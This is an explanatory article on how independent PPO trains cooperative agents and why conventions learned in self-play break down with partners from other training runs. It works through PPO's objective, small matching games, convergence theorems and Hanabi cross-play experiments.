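# Independent PPO in cooperative games and why its conventions fail with new partners

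## Independent PPO, self-play and cross-play

Independent PPO (IPPO) trains a team of artificial agents to play a cooperative game by running proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, separately for each player. The players all learn at the same time by trial and error, and teams trained this way often come close to the maximum score. But the score can collapse when players from different teams are paired, even if the teams were trained with the same code and differ only in their random seeds. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) contrast this with people, who in many coordination problems can reason independently and still arrive at compatible ways of playing.

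### Cooperative games as Dec-POMDPs

Researchers usually model a cooperative game as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines this as a set of agents, a set of states the game can be in, a set of actions and a set of observations for each agent, probabilities for the next state and for what each agent observes, and one reward function. The model also includes a horizon (the number of steps) or a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less. All agents receive the same reward, so none can gain at another's expense. The problem is difficult because each agent must act on its own observations alone.

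*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer et al., 2025) uses a small game from earlier work that has all of these parts. A pet is a cat or a dog with equal probability, and at first only Alice sees it. She can switch a signal on, switch it off, reveal the pet to Bob at a loss of 3 points, or gain 1 point by bailing out. Unless Alice has bailed out, Bob then either guesses the pet, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or bails out and gains 1 point. The state is the pet together with whatever Alice has done. Alice's observation is the pet, and Bob's is the signal, or the pet if Alice revealed it. The pair earns 10 points every time if "on" stands for the cat and "off" for the dog, or if they use the opposite code.

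An agent's policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history of its own observations and actions. A joint policy is one such rule per agent, and the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual ones:

$$\pi(a_t \mid \tau_t) = \prod_i \pi^i(a^i_t \mid \tau^i_t)$$

Here $\tau^i_t$ is agent *i*'s history up to step *t*. Finding the best joint policy exactly is infeasible for all but tiny games, because the computation required grows roughly doubly exponentially in the worst case. This is one reason researchers use learning methods to approximate the best policy.

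### How PPO changes a policy

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which was designed for a single agent. The algorithm trains a policy (the "actor") and a value function *V* (the "critic"), which estimates how much reward is still to come from a given state. Both are normally neural networks.

Each round of training starts with sampling, in which the program runs many copies of the game in parallel under the current policy for a fixed number of steps and stores the observations, actions and rewards. Forkel and colleagues ran 1,024 copies of the card game Hanabi for 128 steps each, a total of 131,072 steps per round. They trained for ten billion steps, or about 76,000 rounds.

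The program then works out, for every action in the sample, whether it turned out better or worse than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. This quantity is the advantage. Its true value is unknown, so PPO estimates it from the critic's errors. The error at step *t* compares what the critic predicted with the reward that came plus the prediction one step later:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

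The estimate adds up these errors from step *t* onwards, with weights that shrink:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much weight the sum gives to later errors. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) describes it as a compromise between bias and variance. At λ = 0, only the first error counts, so the estimate varies little from sample to sample, but any mistake the critic makes about the next state biases it. At λ = 1, the critic's later predictions cancel out, which leaves the rewards that actually followed minus the critic's initial estimate. A wrong critic then no longer biases the policy update, but the estimate is noisy because it depends on every random event in the rest of the episode. With γ =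 0.99 and λ = 0.95, an error twenty steps ahead carries about 29% of full weight; with λ = 0.5, it carries less than a millionth.

In the last stage the program adjusts the policy so that actions with positive advantage become more probable and the others less so. It reuses the same sample for several passes, and this is where simpler methods tend to go wrong, since repeated passes can push the policy much too far. PPO therefore tracks the ratio between an action's new probability and the probability it had when the sample was collected:

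$$\rho_t(\theta) = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\ /\ \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where θ stands for the network's current weights and "old" marks the policy that collected the sample. PPO then maximises the clipped objective:

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t(\theta)\hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

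Suppose that ε = 0.2 and that an action with a positive advantage had probability 0.5 before a round of updates. Raising its probability improves the objective only up to 0.6, where the ratio is 1.2. For an action with a negative advantage, lowering the probability stops helping at 0.4. The clipping is one-sided because the formula takes a minimum, so the full penalty still applies if the probability has moved in the wrong direction. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that the initial random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, clipping at ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. The same objective without clipping averaged −0.39, below the initial random policy.

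PPO can also add an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices random:

$$\text{Ent}(\pi(\cdot \mid s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s)$$

With two actions, a policy that picks each half the time has entropy 0.69. The entropy falls to 0.33 if the policy picks one action 90% of the time, and to 0 if it always picks the same one. The complete objective is the clipped term, minus a penalty for the critic's squared error, plus the entropy multiplied by the entropy coefficient α. The coefficient's original purpose was to encourage exploration by keeping an agent from settling on one action before it has tried the rest.

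### What "independent" means

IPPO applies this procedure to each member of a team. In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) give each agent a critic that takes only that agent's local observation as input. Each agent computes its advantages from this critic and the team reward, and clips its policy update separately. The main alternative, multi-agent PPO (MAPPO), keeps the local policies but gives the critic information about the whole game. The critic is used only during training, so MAPPO agents also act on local observations alone.

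An IPPO agent has no separate model of its partners and treats them as part of its environment. Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley (2021) explain in *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* that rewards and state changes depend on everyone's actions, so the same action in the same situation begins to have different results as the other agents learn. If Alice switches the signal on for a cat, the reward depends on how Bob currently reads "on", which changes with every update. Single-agent convergence guarantees therefore no longer hold. Most authors treat this changing environment as a defect, although LeRoy and Kolb (2025) suggest in *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* that it may be a useful feature.

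The word "independent" can also mislead. The probability of a joint action is the product of the agents' individual action probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and the gradient of the team's return with respect to one agent's weights involves only that agent's policy and the shared reward. Amato notes that, for plain policy gradients, agents that update at the same time on the same data therefore follow the same gradient as a single learner improving the joint policy. This is only approximately true of IPPO because it uses local critics and clipping. Even so, IPPO broadly pushes a team towards a high score when its own members play together, and its objective has no term for how well they play with other partners.

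Papers also use the name IPPO for two different arrangements. In the first, each agent has its own networks. LeRoy and Kolb use this arrangement, as does *EU-ETS under attack?* (2026), a study of carbon prices and the power sector, where adding an agent does not change the size of the existing networks. In the second, all agents use one set of weights and differ only in their observations, which often include an index number identifying the player. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, Lee and colleagues, and Forkel and colleagues all use shared weights. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) calls the shared version IPPO-PS, but most papers do not distinguish the two by name. Amato points out that the standard implementations share weights and so are not strictly decentralised.

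Whether teammates share weights matters less than one might expect when they play with new partners. Shared weights help teammates coordinate with each other, but not with agents from another team, whose weights come from a separate training run.

### How IPPO became a standard baseline

Before 2020, many researchers expected independent learning to do badly in cooperative games, and most new algorithms gave the learner central information during training. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested IPPO on 16 maps of the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which each agent controls one unit in a battle against the game's built-in opponent. IPPO won 80% of test battles on the hard map "corridor", compared with the 0% then reported for MAPPO, and 60% on another hard map, "6h vs 8z", compared with about 9%. It also beat QMIX, a leading method that combines the agents' value estimates centrally,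 on three difficult maps. When the researchers removed clipping from both the policy and the critic, IPPO performed poorly on all six maps they examined. Lowering the learning rate did not make up for this, so they suggested that clipping protects learners from some of the instability their partners cause.

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2022) judged those first results worse than QMIX overall, but got better results from their own, more carefully tuned versions. IPPO and MAPPO performed similarly across 23 StarCraft maps, with IPPO at 98.4% on corridor and 84.4% on 6h vs 8z, so the large gap between the two methods in 2020 probably came more from tuning than from the critics. In Hanabi, where the maximum score is 25, IPPO averaged 24.00 with two players against 23.89 for MAPPO, but fell behind with five players, at 20.75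 against 23.04.

These results made IPPO an attractive baseline because it is simple and was hard to beat. However, both papers scored each team only with the partners it had trained with. A score of 24.00 in Hanabi could therefore be reached even if every team had worked out its own private code.

### Self-play and cross-play

Self-play (SP) means training or testing agents with their own training partners. The self-play return of a joint policy is the expected total reward when all its members play together:

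$$J_{SP}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_{t+1}\right]$$

Cross-play (XP) means testing agents with partners from a different training run. Usually the runs differ only in their seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the network's initial weights and the actions it samples. For two two-player teams, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, Forkel and colleagues define the cross-play return as the average over both ways of mixing them:

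$$J_{XP}(\pi_1,\pi_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[J_{SP}(\pi_1^1,\pi_2^2) + J_{SP}(\pi_2^1,\pi_1^2)\right]$$

The superscript gives the seat and the subscript gives the team. Both mixtures count because the seats can have different jobs, as Alice's and Bob's do.

With several teams the results form a cross-play matrix. The numbers below are invented, for a game with a maximum of 25:

| | Second player from run A | Second player from run B | Second player from run C |
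|---|---|---|---|
| **First player from run A** | 24 | 3 | 21 |
| **First player from run B** | 5 | 23 | 4 |
| **First player from run C** | 19 | 2 | 25 |

The diagonal holds the self-play scores, which average 24. The other six cells hold the cross-play scores, which average 9. The SP–XP gap is thus 15 points, and a paper that reported only the diagonal would hide it. No pair scores close to the cross-play average. Runs A and C play fairly well together, with a cross-play return of (21 + 19)/2 = 20, while B scores 4 with A and 3 with C. A and C have probably learned similar ways of playing, and B a different one.

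The error bars on such averages call for caution, because the six cells come from only three training runs and one odd run affects four of them. Forkel and colleagues show that the usual average is a sound estimate of mean cross-play, but that the usual standard error is unreliable because it treats the cells as independent. They propose training fresh teams for every comparison. This takes a lot of computing, which is partly why they kept the usual method for their own main Hanabi results.

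### Conventions and symmetries

Suppose two drivers meet on an unmarked road, and each keeps to their own left or right. They earn 1 point if they make the same choice and 0 otherwise. "Keep left" is a convention, or shared way of acting, because it works only if both drivers follow it and "keep right" would work just as well.

The road game also has a symmetry, that is, a relabelling of states, observations and actions that leaves the game unchanged. If "left" and "right" trade names for both drivers, every pair of choices earns what it earned before. (Swapping the names for one driver only is not a symmetry, since matching choices would become a collision.) Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, state the condition formally. A relabelling φ is a symmetry if it preserves the transition probabilities, the observation probabilities and the rewards, so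 that for instance

$$R(\phi(s'), \phi(a), \phi(s)) = R(s', a, s)$$

for all states and actions. The relabelling turns the joint policy "both keep left" into "both keep right". A joint policy that changes in this way is symmetry-breaking. One that stays the same, such as both drivers tossing a fair coin, is a symmetric policy (the papers say "symmetry-equivariant"). In the road game the coin-tossers earn only half a point on average, so self-play training has every reason to break the symmetry.

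A small difference in the random initial weights can decide which side the drivers settle on. Suppose both drivers start out keeping left with probability 0.52. Going left then earns 0.52 on average and going right 0.48, while the policy as a whole earns about 0.50. Left has a small positive advantage, so PPO makes it more probable for both drivers, which increases its advantage in the next round. This repeats until both nearly always keep left. A run that starts at 0.48 ends up on the right in the same way. Both teams earn a full point in self-play but nothing in cross-play. Hu and colleagues attribute this failure to how symmetries are broken in training. Agents that train together can coordinate on how to break a symmetry, but there is no guarantee that separate runs will break it the same way.

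Conventions can also arise without exact symmetries. Two ways of playing may earn the same score even though no relabelling turns one into the other, and a learner must still end up with one of them.

PPO's settings also affect the SP–XP gap. Forkel and colleagues suggest that a critic whose errors favour one side of a symmetry can lead the policy to break it. If so, a low λ should widen the gap, because it makes PPO rely more on the critic. They tested this in two-player Hanabi with an entropy coefficient α of 0.05, and each policy always took its most probable action at test time. At λ = 0.9, self-play and cross-play scores were both about 24.5. At λ = 0.5, self-play was still 24.43 but cross-play fell to 7.94, and at λ = 1 both dropped to 14.96. The size of the effect is very uncertain, since there were only four seeds per setting and the cross-play score at λ = 0.5 had a standard error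 of 9.60. Cross-play also did not fall steadily as λ decreased, since it was 20.09 at λ = 0. α also strongly affects cross-play, and in the same paper a high enough α closes most of the gap in Hanabi.

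## Matching games small enough to calculate

In a matching game with one round and two or three actions, a few lines of algebra are enough to follow how a convention forms. In a game like Hanabi, conventions form over billions of training steps, too many to follow by hand. The two agents in a matching game act simultaneously, see nothing beforehand and receive the same reward, so a policy is just one probability per action. The calculations below use the exact gradient of the team's average reward, which a policy-gradient learner such as PPO estimates from samples.

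### Two actions

In the road game, let agent 1 choose the first action with probability *p* and agent 2 with probability *q*. They earn 1 point if both choose the first action or both choose the second, so their average reward is

$$J = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

A neural network does not output *p* directly. It outputs a logit *x*, which can be any number, and a formula turns this into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

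A logit of 0 gives *p* = 0.5, and a logit of 2.2 gives *p* = 0.9. A small increase in *x* raises *p* at the rate *p*(1−*p*). A small increase in *p* raises the reward at the rate 2*q*−1, because the first action earns *q* on average and the second earns 1−*q*. Multiplying the two rates gives the gradient on agent 1's logit:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x} = p(1-p)(2q-1)$$

Agent 2's gradient is the same with *p* and *q* exchanged. Both gradients are special cases of a general formula in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Decentralized Softmax Gradient Play* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2022). In a one-round game, that formula's gradient with respect to an action's logit is the action's probability times its advantage.

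The factor 2*q*−1 depends only on the partner and is positive when the partner chooses the first action more than half the time, so each agent moves towards the action its partner currently favours. The factor *p*(1−*p*) scales the speed of this change. It is 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 and about 0.01 at *p* = 0.99, so an agent that already chooses one action almost every time changes very slowly.

At *p* = *q* = 1/2 both gradients are zero, and exact learners that start there stay there. To see what happens nearby, write *p* = 1/2 + *a* and *q* = 1/2 + *b*. The average reward becomes

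$$J = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2ab$$

The reward rises above 1/2 when both agents lean the same way, so that *a* and *b* have the same sign, and falls below 1/2 when they lean in opposite directions. This makes the balance point a saddle. Near it, agent 1's logit *x* changes at the rate *y*/8, where *y* is agent 2's logit, and *y* changes at the rate *x*/8. The sum *x* + *y*, which measures the shared lean, therefore grows in proportion to its size, while the difference *x* − *y* shrinks.

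Suppose agent 1 starts at *p* = 0.60 and agent 2 at *q* = 0.45. Agent 1 favors the first action and agent 2 the second, but agent 1's preference is stronger, so agent 2 switches and both end up choosing the first action. With exact gradients and small steps, the pair always ends on the first action if *p* + *q* starts above 1, and on the second if it starts below 1.

The starting lean can be tiny. If both agents begin at 0.51 and the step size is 0.1, they reach 0.9 after about 410 updates. If they begin at 0.501, they need about 590, so starting ten times closer to the balance point adds only about 180 updates. Starting exactly at 1/2 would not prevent this drift in practice, because agents learn from samples. With a critic that correctly predicts a reward of 1/2, each agent's sampled update pushes it towards the action its partner happened to choose more often in that sample. An ordinary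 chance split, such as 510 to 490 in a thousand plays, is enough to start the process.

If the random initial weights favour neither action, half of all runs end on the first action and half on the second. Two separate runs then match with probability 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2. Two agents choosing at random would match just as often, so training raises an agent's average score by half a point with its own partner but does not raise it with a partner from another run. Treutlein and colleagues describe the same outcome for robots that learn in self-play to avoid each other by swerving left or right. Robots from different runs crash half the time.

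### Ten levers

In the road game no policy does better than 1/2 with a stranger, so the game itself could be the reason for a low score. Hu and colleagues use a game in which a much better choice exists. Two players each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, they get a reward of 1.0 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they pull different levers, they get nothing.

Suppose both learners start by pulling every lever with probability 0.1. The average reward is then 0.1 for pulling a 1.0 lever, 0.09 for pulling the 0.9 lever, and 0.099 for the policy as a whole. The advantage is +0.001 for each of the nine better levers and −0.009 for the 0.9 lever, so the first update makes the 0.9 lever less likely. The other nine levers have identical rewards. As in the road game, a small shared preference for one of them grows until both agents nearly always pull it, and they earn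 1.0.

A second run does the same with its own lever. The two runs choose the same lever with probability 1/9, so cross-play averages about 0.11, and the SP–XP gap is 0.89 out of a possible 1. Hu and colleagues trained self-play agents on this game with 30 seeds. The agents scored 1.0 in training but failed when paired with agents from other runs. The researchers computed the true gradient at every step, so sampling noise and critic error can't explain the result.

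Two players who looked for a lever that stands out would pull the 0.9 lever and earn 0.9 at their first meeting. Hu and colleagues used this example to introduce Other-Play, a training method that learns to make this choice. But the choice works only if the partner reasons the same way, and it earns nothing with a partner trained by ordinary self-play. Treutlein and colleagues point out that the best reply to a population of self-play agents is to pick at random among the nine 1.0 levers, which earns only 0.11 on average. Coordination with strangers therefore depends on how both players were trained.

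Hu and colleagues also write that algorithms that optimise team performance in self-play would never choose the 0.9 lever. This is true of an algorithm that finds the best joint policy, but a gradient learner can settle on the 0.9 lever. An agent does better by choosing that lever if its partner pulls it more than 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times as often as any other. If both agents start with 12% on the 0.9 lever and 9.8% on each of the others, following the exact gradient leads them both to choose the 0.9 lever. Neither can then gain by switching alone, even though matching on any of the other nine levers would give a higher reward.

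### A safe third action

A wrong guess in the lever game costs only the missed reward. Forkel and colleagues give a game in which conventions can do active harm:

| | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 | Partner plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays 1** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Agent plays 2** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Agent plays 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A team can earn at most 2 in self-play, by always playing action 1 or always playing action 2. Swapping the names of these two actions leaves the game unchanged, so there is no reason to expect one convention more often than the other. In a large population of such teams, half the pairings across teams earn 2 and half earn −2, for an average of 0. Action 3 is the best symmetric policy, and it needs no convention because it earns 1 whatever the partner does.

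When does a learner have a reason to give up the safe action? Let the partner play the three actions with probabilities *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃. Action 1 earns 2*q*₁ − 2*q*₂ + *q*₃ on average. The safe action earns 1, which is the same as *q*₁ + *q*₂ + *q*₃. The difference between them is

$$(2q_1 - 2q_2 + q_3) - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3) = q_1 - 3q_2$$

Action 1 is therefore better than the safe action exactly when the partner plays action 1 more than three times as often as action 2. How often the partner plays safe does not affect the comparison. If the partner plays safe 95% of the time, action 1 in 4% of games and action 2 in 1%, action 1 is still better, with an expected payoff of 1.01.

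The same inequality applies to a stranger drawn from a population in which each member always plays action 1 or always plays action 2. Action 1 is the better choice only if more than three quarters of that population plays it. Once a team has begun to favor action 1, a training partner easily plays it often enough to meet this condition, but a stranger from a separate run has only an even chance of playing it.

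Training on this game first moves towards action 3, the safe action that would work with strangers, rather than straight to a convention. Against a partner who plays all three actions equally often, the safe action earns 1 and actions 1 and 2 each earn 1/3. But if both agents favour, say, action 1 over action 2, that preference keeps growing, and once the ratio passes three to one, action 1 earns more than the safe action. If the preference starts out very small, exact learners can stay near the safe action for a long time, because they rarely play the other two by the time it has grown. They eventually leave, because the team's average reward rises from 1 to 1 + *e*² if both agents move a small probability *e* from action 3 to action 1. In Forkel and colleagues' runs, the teams broke the symmetry unless the entropy bonus was large.

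The three games compare as follows. The last column gives the reward when both partners follow the best symmetric policy.

| Game | Self-play optimum | Average cross-play between separate optimal teams | Best symmetric policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two actions | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ten levers | 1 | 0.11 | 0.9 |
| Safe third action | 2 | 0 | 1 |

In the lever game and the three-action game, the best symmetric policy scores lower in self-play than the conventions do. A training method that ranks policies by self-play score alone will therefore rank the conventions higher, even though they fail with new partners.

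### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Most of the theory on whether independent policy-gradient learners converge concerns Markov potential games. In these multi-step games, if one agent changes its policy while the others keep theirs, its return changes by the same amount as a single function shared by all agents, called the potential. Fully cooperative games belong to this class because the shared return can serve as the potential. The theorems concern Nash equilibria, which are joint policies where no agent can increase its return by changing only its own policy.

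*Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) proves the main positive result. If every agent follows its own gradient at the same time, the team comes within ε of an equilibrium, meaning that no agent could gain more than ε by changing its policy alone. This takes at most on the order of 1/ε² updates with exact gradients and 1/ε⁶ with sampled ones. The proof works because the agents' separate gradient steps on their own returns add up to one gradient step on the potential.

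*Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) proves a similar result. The number of steps independent learners need grows with the sum of their action counts, whereas for a central learner that chooses everyone's actions it grows with the product. With five agents and ten actions each, the sum is 50 and the product is 100,000. But the central learner provably finds the best joint policy, while the independent learners find only an equilibrium. Which equilibrium they reach is, in the paper's word, "uncertain", because it depends on the starting point and on the shape of the potential around each equilibrium.

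The same paper describes that shape for two kinds of equilibrium. If every agent would lose by changing alone, the equilibrium is a peak of the potential, and learners that start close enough to it will converge to it. If every agent plays all its actions with some probability, the equilibrium is a saddle. In the road game, the two conventions are the peaks and the pair of coin-tossers is the saddle. The lever game has ten peaks. The peak for the 0.9 lever is slightly lower than the others, but a run that ends there would still count as a success under the theorems.

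These two results assume that learners adjust the probabilities directly. Neural networks adjust logits, as in the calculations above, which makes convergence harder to prove. If agent 1 always plays the first action and agent 2 always plays the second, the factors *p*(1−*p*) and *q*(1−*q*) are both zero, so the gradient vanishes even though either agent would gain by switching. Zhang and colleagues prove that learners who adjust logits still reach an equilibrium in the limit, provided that the policies with zero gradient are isolated points. Their bound on the speed of convergence contains a constant that can be arbitrarily bad. The road game meets the condition because its only policies with zero gradient are the balance point and the four corners. The three-action game doesn't, because if one agent always plays safe, the other can mix actions 1 and 2 in any ratio up to three to one without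 giving either agent a reason to change. Zhang and colleagues think the condition is stricter than necessary, but they have no proof without it.

Later work has mainly made convergence faster. *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2022) removed the convergence bound's explicit dependence on the number of states. *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studied natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales each step, and improved the bound's dependence on ε from 1/ε² to 1/ε under additional assumptions. Faster convergence doesn't affect cross-play, because training still converges to whichever equilibrium is nearby.

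A smaller group of papers studies which equilibrium learners reach. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, tested this on Stag Hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together or settle for less on their own. Plain policy gradient reached the cooperative outcome from only 27.0% of the starting policies on a 21 × 21 grid. When each learner also accounted for how its own policy would change its partner's later updates, the share rose to 42.6%. The method makes learners more likely to reach a target chosen in advance, for example because it gives a higher reward. In the road game both conventions give the same reward, so reward provides no basis for choosing the target.

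*Equilibrium Selection for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies learning rules that provably end on the joint actions with the highest potential, which in a cooperative game are those with the highest team reward. In the lever game, such a rule would exclude the 0.9 lever, the only one that strangers could have agreed on, and leave the other nine tied. Better optimisation of the team's reward therefore does not narrow the SP–XP gap in this game.

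The theorems for potential games also assume that all agents see the full state. The matching games meet this assumption because they have no hidden information, but Hanabi and most other Dec-POMDPs do not. In those games, the theorems do not guarantee even that the agents converge to an equilibrium.

### Why clipping does not choose a convention

PPO differs from plain policy gradient mainly in its clipped objective, but clipping has no effect on the first step of each round of updates. Schulman and colleagues note that the clipped and unclipped objectives agree to first order at the policy that collected the sample, where every probability ratio is 1. The first step therefore follows the ordinary policy gradient, which moves the team further towards whichever convention it already leans to.

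Clipping spreads the move over several rounds but does not change its direction. It matters only later in a round, when the ratio has moved, and the next round starts from the new policy with a new limit. With ε = 0.2, two agents that started at *p* = 0.51 and moved to the limit each round would reach 0.612, 0.734 and 0.881, and in the fourth round the limit would be above 1.

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that clipping removes the incentive to move the ratio past the limit but does not bound the ratio itself. *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity* (2022) adds that how far the ratio moves depends partly on the learning rate. The same paper shows how changes combine when agents clip separately. If two agents each raise an action's probability by 20%, the probability of the joint action rises by 44%. In its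 StarCraft experiments, limiting the joint ratio worked better than limiting each agent's ratio separately. Such limits can make learning steadier, but a run still has to settle on one convention or the other.

By symmetry, changing the clipping range ε cannot make separate PPO runs of the road game more likely to agree. For any run that ends on the first action, swapping the names of the two actions in the initial weights and in every sampled choice gives another possible run that ends on the second. This works because the clipped objective contains only probability ratios and advantages, so its updates are the same with the names swapped. The two runs are equally likely if the initial weights favour neither action. Changing ε may change where a particular run ends, but both actions remain equally likely overall, and two separate runs still match half the time.

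The argument rules out a preference for one convention, but not a training method that stops runs from splitting between conventions. The entropy bonus also treats all actions alike, and in the three-action game a large enough bonus replaces the two opposed peaks with a single symmetric one, while clipping leaves both in place.

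## Hanabi: separately trained teams that misread each other's hints

In the card game Hanabi, players get much of what they know about their own cards from their partners, so a convention can determine what an action means as well as which action to take. The matching games have no hidden information, so a convention there only determines which action both players take.

### The rules

*Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules that most of this research uses. Two to five players share a deck of 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards facing outwards, so that only the partner can see them. The team builds one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for each card on the stacks. The maximum score is 25, although some shuffles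 make it impossible to reach.

On each turn a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. A played card goes on its stack if it is the next one needed; otherwise the team loses one of its three lives. A hint uses one of eight tokens, and discarding a card restores one. The player giving a hint names a colour or a rank, which identifies every matching card in the partner's hand. At least one card must match, and a hint is always true. With two players this makes 20 possible actions: five plays, five discards, five colour hints and five rank hints.

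The game ends when the team completes all the stacks, loses its third life, or empties the deck and takes one last round of turns. Muglich and colleagues use strict scoring, under which a team that loses its third life gets 0, however many cards it has placed.

### One hint, two possible meanings

Suppose the red stack is at 2 and the other stacks are empty. Bob has just drawn a red 3, his only 3, and Alice can see it. Alice hints "3", so Bob learns that his newest card is a 3.

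Taken literally, the hint means that this card is a 3 and Bob's other cards are not. The deck has ten 3s, two of them red. If Bob sees no 3 in Alice's hand or the discard pile, his card is red with probability 2/10, so playing it would lose a life four times out of five. This knowledge is grounded, meaning the rules guarantee it whoever the partner is.

But suppose Alice and Bob have a convention that a rank hint on a new card means "play it". Bob then plays the card and the team scores. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, describe a trained agent, Rank Bot, that interprets the hint this way. They also trained a Color Bot, which signals playable cards by colour, by giving it extra reward for colour hints early in training. In Alice's place, Color Bot would hint "red". If Bob has no other red card and sees none outside the stack, eight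 red cards are unaccounted for and two of them are 3s, so taken literally, the hint still gives the card only a 25% chance of being playable. Either hint works if both players know the convention. No relabelling of the game turns a rank hint into a colour hint, so the choice between these two conventions does not come from a symmetry.

People rely heavily on such conventions. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) calculated the literal risk of every play in 425 games between people on hanab.live. The plays failed 26.2 percentage points less often than the literal risk predicted. On the same turns, the card with the lowest literal risk would have failed 15.6% of the time, while the cards people chose failed 5.3% of the time. A partner who simply tends to hint playable cards would produce a similar difference, so this doesn't prove that the players had an agreed code.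 But the site's community publishes and teaches a system of conventions that strangers there can draw on, while agents from separate training runs have no such shared source.

### The 2020 experiment

Hu and colleagues tested how separately trained agents play together. They used the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the best reinforcement learning method for Hanabi. SAD trains a network to estimate each action's value, or how much reward will follow it, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. During training, the agent sometimes explores by making a random move instead. SAD then also shows the partner the move the agent would otherwise have made, so the partner can more easily learn what the agent's moves signal.

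The researchers trained 12 SAD models, using four network designs with three seeds each. Each design had one or two ordinary layers followed by two recurrent layers, which give the network a memory, and some designs added a shortcut around the recurrent layers. Every model played with every other in both seats, for 10,000 games per pairing. The models averaged 23.97 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play.

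Leaving out the worst of the twelve models raises average cross-play only to 3.02, so one bad model did not cause this result. The different network designs do not explain it either, because Hu and colleagues report that SAD models failed to coordinate with any other SAD model, including those of the same design. At least one earlier self-play agent was an exception, scoring 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in seed. However, the researchers had picked it from the published models for a test with people because of its cross-play score, so it is weak evidence about the average.

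### Reading an agent's conventions

A low score shows that two agents' conventions clash, but not what the conventions are, so Hu and colleagues built a response matrix for some of the agents. Each row is an action the partner has just taken, and the entries give the share of times the agent responds with each of its own actions on the next turn. They calculated these shares from 1,000 games of self-play and published the quarter of the matrix that shows how agents respond to the ten hints with plays and discards. For each training method, they compared the agent with the highest cross-play score to its worst partner.

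The two SAD agents had very different matrices. One of them hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while its partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card". The percentages below are invented, but they show how such a clash would look:

| Answer to a hint of the fifth colour | Discard first card | Play second card | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent A** | 85% | 2% | 13% |
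| **Agent B** | 3% | 80% | 17% |

In self-play, each agent's partner responds to the hint as the agent itself would, so either code works. In a mixed team, A gives the hint because B's first card is useless, but B plays its second card, which A did not intend. At the start of a game, only the fifteen 1s in the 50-card deck can go on a stack, so a card played blindly fails 70% of the time, and three failures end the game. The opposite mistake is less noticeable. B gives the hint because it wants A to play a card, but A discards one instead, and if the discarded card is a 5, the team can no longer complete that card's colour.

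Response matrices can also reveal a broken symmetry. Swapping the names of Hanabi's colours leaves the game unchanged, so an agent that treats all colours alike must have the same numbers in all five colour rows. If the rows differ, training has given particular colours meanings specific to that run. If two runs each assign the same five instructions at random, one to each colour, they will agree on one colour on average and have a 1 in 120 chance of agreeing on all five.

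A team can still have a private code when the rows are equal. Hu and colleagues found that an agent trained to respect the colour symmetry used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". An agent from another run could just as well have learned to use a different position.

The matrices are a rough tool because they average over whole games and ignore which cards a hint touched. An agent that always plays the hinted card would spread its plays across all five positions, so the matrices might not show this grounded habit.

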